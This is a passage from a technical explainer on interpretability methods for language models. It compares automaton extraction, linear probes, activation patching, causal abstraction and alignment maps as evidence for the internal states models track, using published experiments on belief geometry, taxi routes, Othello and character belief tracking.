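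Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such processes. One process has only three hidden states and three tokens, but infinitely many beliefs, which form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the correct beliefs, and it reproduced the fractal on inputs not used in the fitting. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fractal did not come from the map alone.

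A second process writes two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next token. The distances between these states in the transformer's activations matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For differences in next-token probabilities, the R² was only 0.31. The transformer therefore keeps information that isn't needed to predict the next token but is needed to predict later ones.

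For this second process, clustering could in principle recover a finite automaton, since the activations gather around 36 points. But Shai and colleagues found the full pattern only when they combined the activations of all layers. Clustering only the final layer's activations would have merged some of the states.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same structure in six pretrained models. Without training them further, they gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the part of the activations that encodes the belief with one encoding a new belief, at the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implies. Substituting a random belief did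 not have this effect.

This result is harder to interpret than the one for small transformers. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, usually predicted about as accurately as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Probes also did surprisingly well on sequences with little or no long-range structure. A model could therefore compute an approximate belief from a short window of letters each time, as Dai and colleagues concluded from their own experiments, instead of updating it step by step. Balcells and colleagues also leave open whether the extra information in the belief affects predictions beyond the next token.

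### When does dividing the activations lose information?

If the activations cluster around a finite number of points, as they did for the process with 36 beliefs, treating each cluster as a state loses nothing important. If they vary continuously, grouping them into states always loses some information, and how much that matters depends on whether small differences between activations fade, build up or determine the output.

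In many processes, two slightly different beliefs about the hidden state become more alike as the reader sees more tokens. This happens when the hidden state changes often, because old evidence soon stops mattering. An automaton with enough regions can then stay close to the right predictions, even though there are infinitely many distinct beliefs.

Differences in belief build up when the hidden state never changes. Suppose a model is inferring which of two people wrote a text, and each word is slightly more typical of the first. One word raises the probability of the first author from 0.50 to 0.52, and 50 words raise it to 0.98. An automaton might instead group all beliefs between 0.45 and 0.55 into one state and update from the middle of that range. Each word then moves the belief from 0.50 to 0.52, which is in the same state, so the automaton starts from 0.50 again at the next word. After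 50 words, it still assigns each author a probability of 0.50.

A Markov chain with the same regions would make a different mistake. It would leave the middle region at the average rate in its training texts, regardless of how much evidence had built up there. In both cases, the error on any single word is small, so a test of next-token predictions after one step could easily miss it.

Small differences also matter near a threshold. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The paper found that the model represents the number of characters already on the line, which it has to track, as a position along a curve in its activations. Nearby counts are close together on the curve, and individual features respond to different stretches of it. The model compares the count with the line width to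 determine whether the next word will fit.

Suppose the line width is 80 characters and we divide the curve into ten states of eight counts each. A six-letter word and the space before it take up seven characters, so they fit after 73 characters but not after 74. Both counts fall in the last state, 73 to 80, so the state doesn't determine whether to break the line. Giving each count from 0 to 80 its own state would fix this, but only for that width. A flat automaton would need 3,321 states to handle every width from 60 to 100 characters, whereas two numbers, the count and the width, are enough to describe the same situations.

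To measure what is lost by grouping activations into regions, an experimenter can replace each activation with the centre of its region while the model runs, much as a codebook does, and compare the model's predictions with the original ones. The comparison should cover long continuations as well as the next token, since the error in the author example appears only after many words.

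## How does an extracted automaton compare with probing and circuit analysis as evidence?

Replacing an activation with the centre of its region shows how a change inside the model affects the output. L* changes only the input, and a probe reads activations without changing them, so extraction, probing and patching support different claims about the state a model tracks.

### What each method establishes

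An extracted automaton shows that the model behaves like that automaton on the continuations tested. The evidence that two prefixes belong in different states is stronger than the evidence that they belong in the same state, because merging them means only that the search found no continuation that separates them. The experimenter also has to assume that the alphabet, the observed output and the test strings suit the question. If they don't, a wrong automaton can pass the tests, as did one extracted from a Qwen3 model that incorrectly rejected every number.

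A probe shows that the activations contain some information in a form that this kind of probe can read. The usual worry is that the probe has learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. Their control tasks replace the real labels with random ones that stay the same wherever a word occurs, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them.

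For parity, we could toss a coin for each of the 8,190 strings of one to twelve letters and train the same kind of probe to reproduce the results from the model's activations. Suppose the probe reads parity with 99% accuracy. If it also reproduces 95% of the coin tosses, it can memorise almost anything, so the 99% is weak evidence about the activations. If it reproduces only 60%, the activations probably represent parity in a fairly simple form. The probe's selectivity is 4 points in the first case and 39 in the second.

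High selectivity doesn't rule out that the probe counts the letters itself, and a control task can't show whether the model uses the information.

Patching shows that a particular activation affects the output on the tested inputs. Researchers who identify a circuit make the stronger claim that a set of components carries out the behaviour. In both cases, the experimenter assumes that the altered run still resembles a normal run of the model. The results may not carry over to other inputs, as with the bracket circuit that researchers traced on lists with one type of bracket.

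| Method | What a good result establishes | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted automaton | The model behaves like this machine on the tested continuations | The alphabet, observed output and test strings suit the question | The search misses a counterexample, or the model reaches the same answers by another mechanism |
| Probe | This kind of probe can read the information from the activations | The probe doesn't compute the answer itself, and the labels don't follow something simpler, such as wording | The model ignores the information |
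| Patching and circuits | These activations or components affect the output on the tested inputs | The altered run resembles normal operation | Other inputs use other components, or several circuits fit equally well |

### Testing a model against a known automaton

The methods are easier to compare when the correct automaton is known. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies models trained on sequences from such automata, including taxi routes and board games.

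A common test for these models is whether the most likely next token is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has learned the right language if, after every prefix, it gives non-zero probability to every legal next token and no others. But a model can come very close to this standard without tracking the state at all.

Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal unless the column is full, so the state is the number of discs in each column. Suppose a model picks one of the seven columns at random on every move. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, the chance that no column is full in a randomly chosen state is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. The model therefore passes the test in more than 99% of states, although its choices don't depend on the board.

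The Myhill–Nerode theorem explains the problem, since the continuation that separates two states may be much longer than one token. Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations in two ways:

- **Compression.** Two prefixes lead to the same state of the true DFA. The model should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** Two prefixes lead to different states. The model should accept some continuations after only one of them, and they should be the same ones as in the DFA.

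A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01. To test compression, the researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after one prefix in a pair and check whether the model accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them. Distinction has two scores, both based on the shortest continuations that separate the prefixes. Recall is the share of true distinguishing continuations that also distinguish the prefixes under the model, and precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that are correct.

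For the taxi experiment, they trained transformers from scratch on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route starts with an origin and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" and "east". The state is the current intersection together with the destination, which makes about 21 million states. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one from random walks:

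| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The figures of 100% for legal turns are rounded. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. A linear probe could decode the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained transformer. Yet when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model accepted the same continuations after both only 10% of the time. Its behaviour therefore depends on more than the current intersection and the destination.

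The length of the continuations makes a large difference. With continuations of one token, the random-walk model's compression score is 100% instead of 50%.

Some of the low scores could occur even if the model had learned the map correctly. A model that represented the map perfectly but always took the shortest route would reject legal detours, so its distinction recall would be low. With simulated traffic, even compression is a doubtful standard, because the turns so far are evidence about where the traffic is. The random-walk model is the fairest test, because any legal turn could come next in its training data.

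The random-walk model's score depends on the threshold for accepting a token. At 0.01, its compression is about 50% and its recall is 100%. At 0.0001, compression rises to 79% and recall is 97%, so the model looks much more coherent. At 0.000001, compression reaches 99%, but recall falls to 11% because the model accepts many illegal turns. No threshold gives a perfect result, but the finding that the model "fails for half the states" depends partly on the threshold chosen.

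Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model's mistakes are not just occasional random errors.

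They also forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with a random legal one. For the model trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced. The models with better compression and distinction scores therefore produced valid routes more often after detours, which the scores for legal next turns would not have predicted.

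Two existing transformers trained on the board game Othello, one on championship games and one on artificial games, did about equally well on legal moves and probes. On compression, the championship model scored 0% and the other 98%. With 10% of moves replaced by random legal ones, the championship model produced valid games 5% of the time and the other model 97%. Here too, the model trained on more varied sequences had learned the states better.

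Vafa and colleagues tested pretrained language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far allow. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but it scored 21% on compression and 56% on distinction recall. The best of the eight models scored 53% on compression, and none scored above 57% on distinction recall.

These scores are harder to interpret than those for taxi routes. The researchers gave a model two lists of statements that allow the same arrangements, and asked after each list whether five further statements were possible. A pair of lists failed if the model's answer to any of the five questions differed between them. Suppose a model gets 84% of the questions right and its errors are independent. Its two answers to a question would then differ about 27% of the time, and all five would match about 21% of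 the time (0.73⁵). Ordinary mistakes could therefore produce GPT-4's score even if the model used the same state for both lists.

All eight models are also old. Newer models still lose track on long inputs in the 2026 StateBench results, but StateBench scores only their answers, not whether they merge and separate prefixes correctly.

### How a language model keeps track of beliefs

Vafa and colleagues treat the model as a black box. Research on how language models track the beliefs of characters in a story has instead traced the mechanism in detail, without extracting an automaton. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

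Take a story in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers a question about Carla's cup as follows:

1. While reading, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the position of each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that go with it, along with the drink's own mark.
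3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their marks reach the last token. Attention finds the drink stored with the same marks and brings back its mark, "second".
4. Attention then uses this mark to find the second drink and copies the word "coffee" to the last token.

They call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks because in each the model retrieves information from an earlier position. The mark works like a pointer in a computer program, which stores the location of a value rather than the value itself.

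To test this, the researchers patched activations between pairs of stories. In the other story, Carla might fill a cup with tea before Bob fills a bottle with water. The question is the same, but the answer is now "tea", the first drink. If the last token holds only a pointer, copying its activation into the original story should make the model look up the first drink there and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

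Patching the last token in any layer from 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer". After layer 56, the same patch changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the last token held the drink itself. The answer "beer" is particularly good evidence because the model would have said "tea" if the patch had just carried over the other story's answer, and there would be no reason to expect "beer" every time if the patch had only disrupted the model.

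Further patches located the earlier steps:

| Where they patched | Layers with an effect | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| Character and container tokens, with the drink tokens held fixed | 20–34 | The original marks |
| Drink tokens | 33–38 | The marks stored with each drink |
| Last token | 34–52 | The pointer to the drink |
| Last token | After 56 | The drink itself |

The first of these patches worked only because the researchers held the drink tokens fixed. Otherwise, the patch would have changed the stored marks and the pointer together, and the model would have found the right drink anyway.

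A similar problem arose when the story stated that one character could see the other. Patching that sentence had an effect in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens had an effect after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch had an effect alone, but the two together did. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between a pointer and the place it points to. A failed patch at one position is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a variable.

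The evidence comes from simple two-character stories, and the model already answers questions about them correctly. Each container is filled only once, so the stories don't show how the model would handle repeated updates, as in the house with 20 people. Prakash and colleagues also leave open exactly what the model retrieves when one character can see another.

An extracted automaton would probably not have revealed the marks. If we reverse the order of the original story, so that Carla fills her cup before Bob fills his bottle, the answers to all questions about beliefs stay the same. The smallest automaton for these questions therefore has one state for both versions. But the model marks coffee as "second" in one version and "first" in the other, and uses this mark to find the answer. Adding questions about who went first would separate the two versions, but wouldn't show that the model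 uses the order to answer questions about drinks.

### Using an automaton to plan a swap

Prakash and colleagues had to propose the steps themselves before testing them. An extracted automaton could supply a hypothesis about the steps, because it predicts what should happen if the model's state changes.

The framework for testing hypotheses of this kind is called causal abstraction. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks, drawing on work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect on the answer as changing that part. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy. For two inputs x and x′, it is the share of cases in which

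N(x; h ← h(x′)) = A(x; v ← v(x′))

On the left side, the network N processes x, but with the activation h set to the value it would have for x′. On the right side, the algorithm A processes x with its variable v set to the value it would have for x′. The measure compares the network with the altered algorithm, whose answer may be wrong for both inputs, as "beer" was.

For the even-a's machine, A is the two-state automaton and v is its state. The test starts with the patch described earlier, which copies the activation at the third letter from the run on aab (Even) into the run on abb (Odd). The model then reads several continuations. If the activation holds the state, the answers should change as the machine predicts:

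| Continuation | After abb | After abb with the state changed to Even |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | reject | accept |
| b | reject | accept |
| a | accept | reject |
| aa | reject | accept |

We need the continuations to tell whether a patch changed the state or only the answer. In a transformer, the last layer's output at the third letter determines the answer there, but no later position uses it, so patching it would change only the first row of the table. A patch that changes every row has altered something that later positions use.

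The experimenter should also swap activations between prefixes in the same state, such as abb and bab. Both have one a, so no answer should change. If any answer does change, the swap has either altered something other than the state or disrupted the model.

The test can be stricter when there is more than one variable. For example, a model might accept only strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. It rejects abb because it has one a, and aab because it has one b. If a part of the model holds only the parity of the a's, copying that part's activations from the run on aab into the run on abb should produce the state "even a's, even b's", and the model should then accept.

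An automaton helps here because it predicts the answer for any new prefix and continuation. The columns of the L* table also supply continuations on which the swap should change the answer. Tamkin and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the codes for two states, though they already knew the automaton.

It can be hard to decide how much of a transformer to patch. If we patch only the activations at the third letter, the model may recompute the old state at later tokens from the first two letters, much as Dai and colleagues found information that was present but bypassed. If we patch all three letters in an early layer, the effect is the same as changing the input from abb to aab, so the patch is guaranteed to succeed. The result is most informative when patching a small part of the activations is enough to change the state.

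There may also be no such part. In models that track shuffles by combining groups of moves, the swap would fail in the middle layers even when the automaton correctly describes their answers.

### Many circuits for the same answers

Even if a swap succeeds, other explanations might also have passed the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. XOR is the parity problem for two-letter strings.

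They tried two common strategies. In the first, they removed parts of the network and kept any remainder that still computed XOR, which gave them 85 circuits. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its inputs. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

In the second, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its variables. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and under their assumptions a network of this depth could implement 56 such formulas. They tested only two. Both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 different ways to fit one or the other to the network.

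As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had only one way of fitting an algorithm to the neurons.

These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from the noise added in training), so there are few ways to test an explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. An automaton can provide more tests, which might also rule out many explanations, but there is no reason to assume that only one would remain. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

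Méloux and colleagues also consider preferring the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this criterion did not identify a unique one. Two circuits can be equally small, and a circuit with one more neuron might better describe what the network does.

### Alignment maps that can fit almost anything

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train an alignment map, which converts the activations into new coordinates and assigns some of these to the variable. They swap those coordinates and convert the result back into ordinary activations. In the standard method, distributed alignment search, the map is linear and amounts to a rotation or reflection.

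Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be as complicated as necessary, almost any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with almost any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can lead to every possible output.

This is roughly because a complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself. If every input leaves different activations, the map can identify the input, compute the variable and put it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the map only has to find some activation that makes the network give the required answer, so the network doesn't need to represent the variable itself.

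In practice, the map can produce successful swaps even when the network hasn't learned the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. Since these models were untrained, the success came from the map.

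Restricting the map to linear functions helps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy followed the model's own performance much more closely than that of nonlinear maps. But Sutter and colleagues have no general argument that models represent variables linearly, and a linear map's accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

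Testing the map on new inputs is another safeguard. Its accuracy was low when the test sentences contained different names from those used in training. A swap test based on an automaton could include this safeguard by training the map on short prefixes and testing it on longer ones and on unseen continuations. Repeating this procedure on a model with random weights would show how much the map can achieve by itself, much as a control task does for a probe.

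This problem is less of a concern for the main results on beliefs, because Prakash and colleagues found the same effects when they patched the whole activation at a token, which needs no trained map. They looked for smaller parts of the activation as an additional step.

### What the uniqueness of the smallest automaton settles

Unlike a circuit, the smallest DFA for a language is unique, which makes disagreements easier to resolve. If two researchers extract different smallest DFAs for the same set of verdicts, there is a string that one machine accepts and the other rejects. Testing the model on that string shows that at least one of them is wrong. Two different circuits may give the same answer to every string, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

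This advantage applies only to behaviour and exact verdicts. It also requires an automaton for the complete language, whereas extraction has tested only a sample of that language.

Even a perfectly extracted automaton doesn't show how the network computes its answers. A network could count a's in a cycle of four (0, 1, 2, 3, then 0 again) and accept if the count is 0 or 2. Its smallest automaton would be the same two-state machine as for a network that tracks only parity. The swap test wouldn't separate the two networks either. Copying the count from aab into abb changes it from 1 to 2, and all later answers change as the two-state machine predicts. Copying it from aab into bbb changes it from 0 to 2, and no answer changes, which the machine also predicts. Passing the swap test therefore shows that the network uses something that determines parity, but it may also track more than parity.

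A probe trained to read the count could help tell these networks apart, and a control task would indicate whether the probe had just memorised the labels. Someone who wants to alter the network would have to deal with four internal values instead of two, but someone who only wants to predict its answers can ignore this difference.
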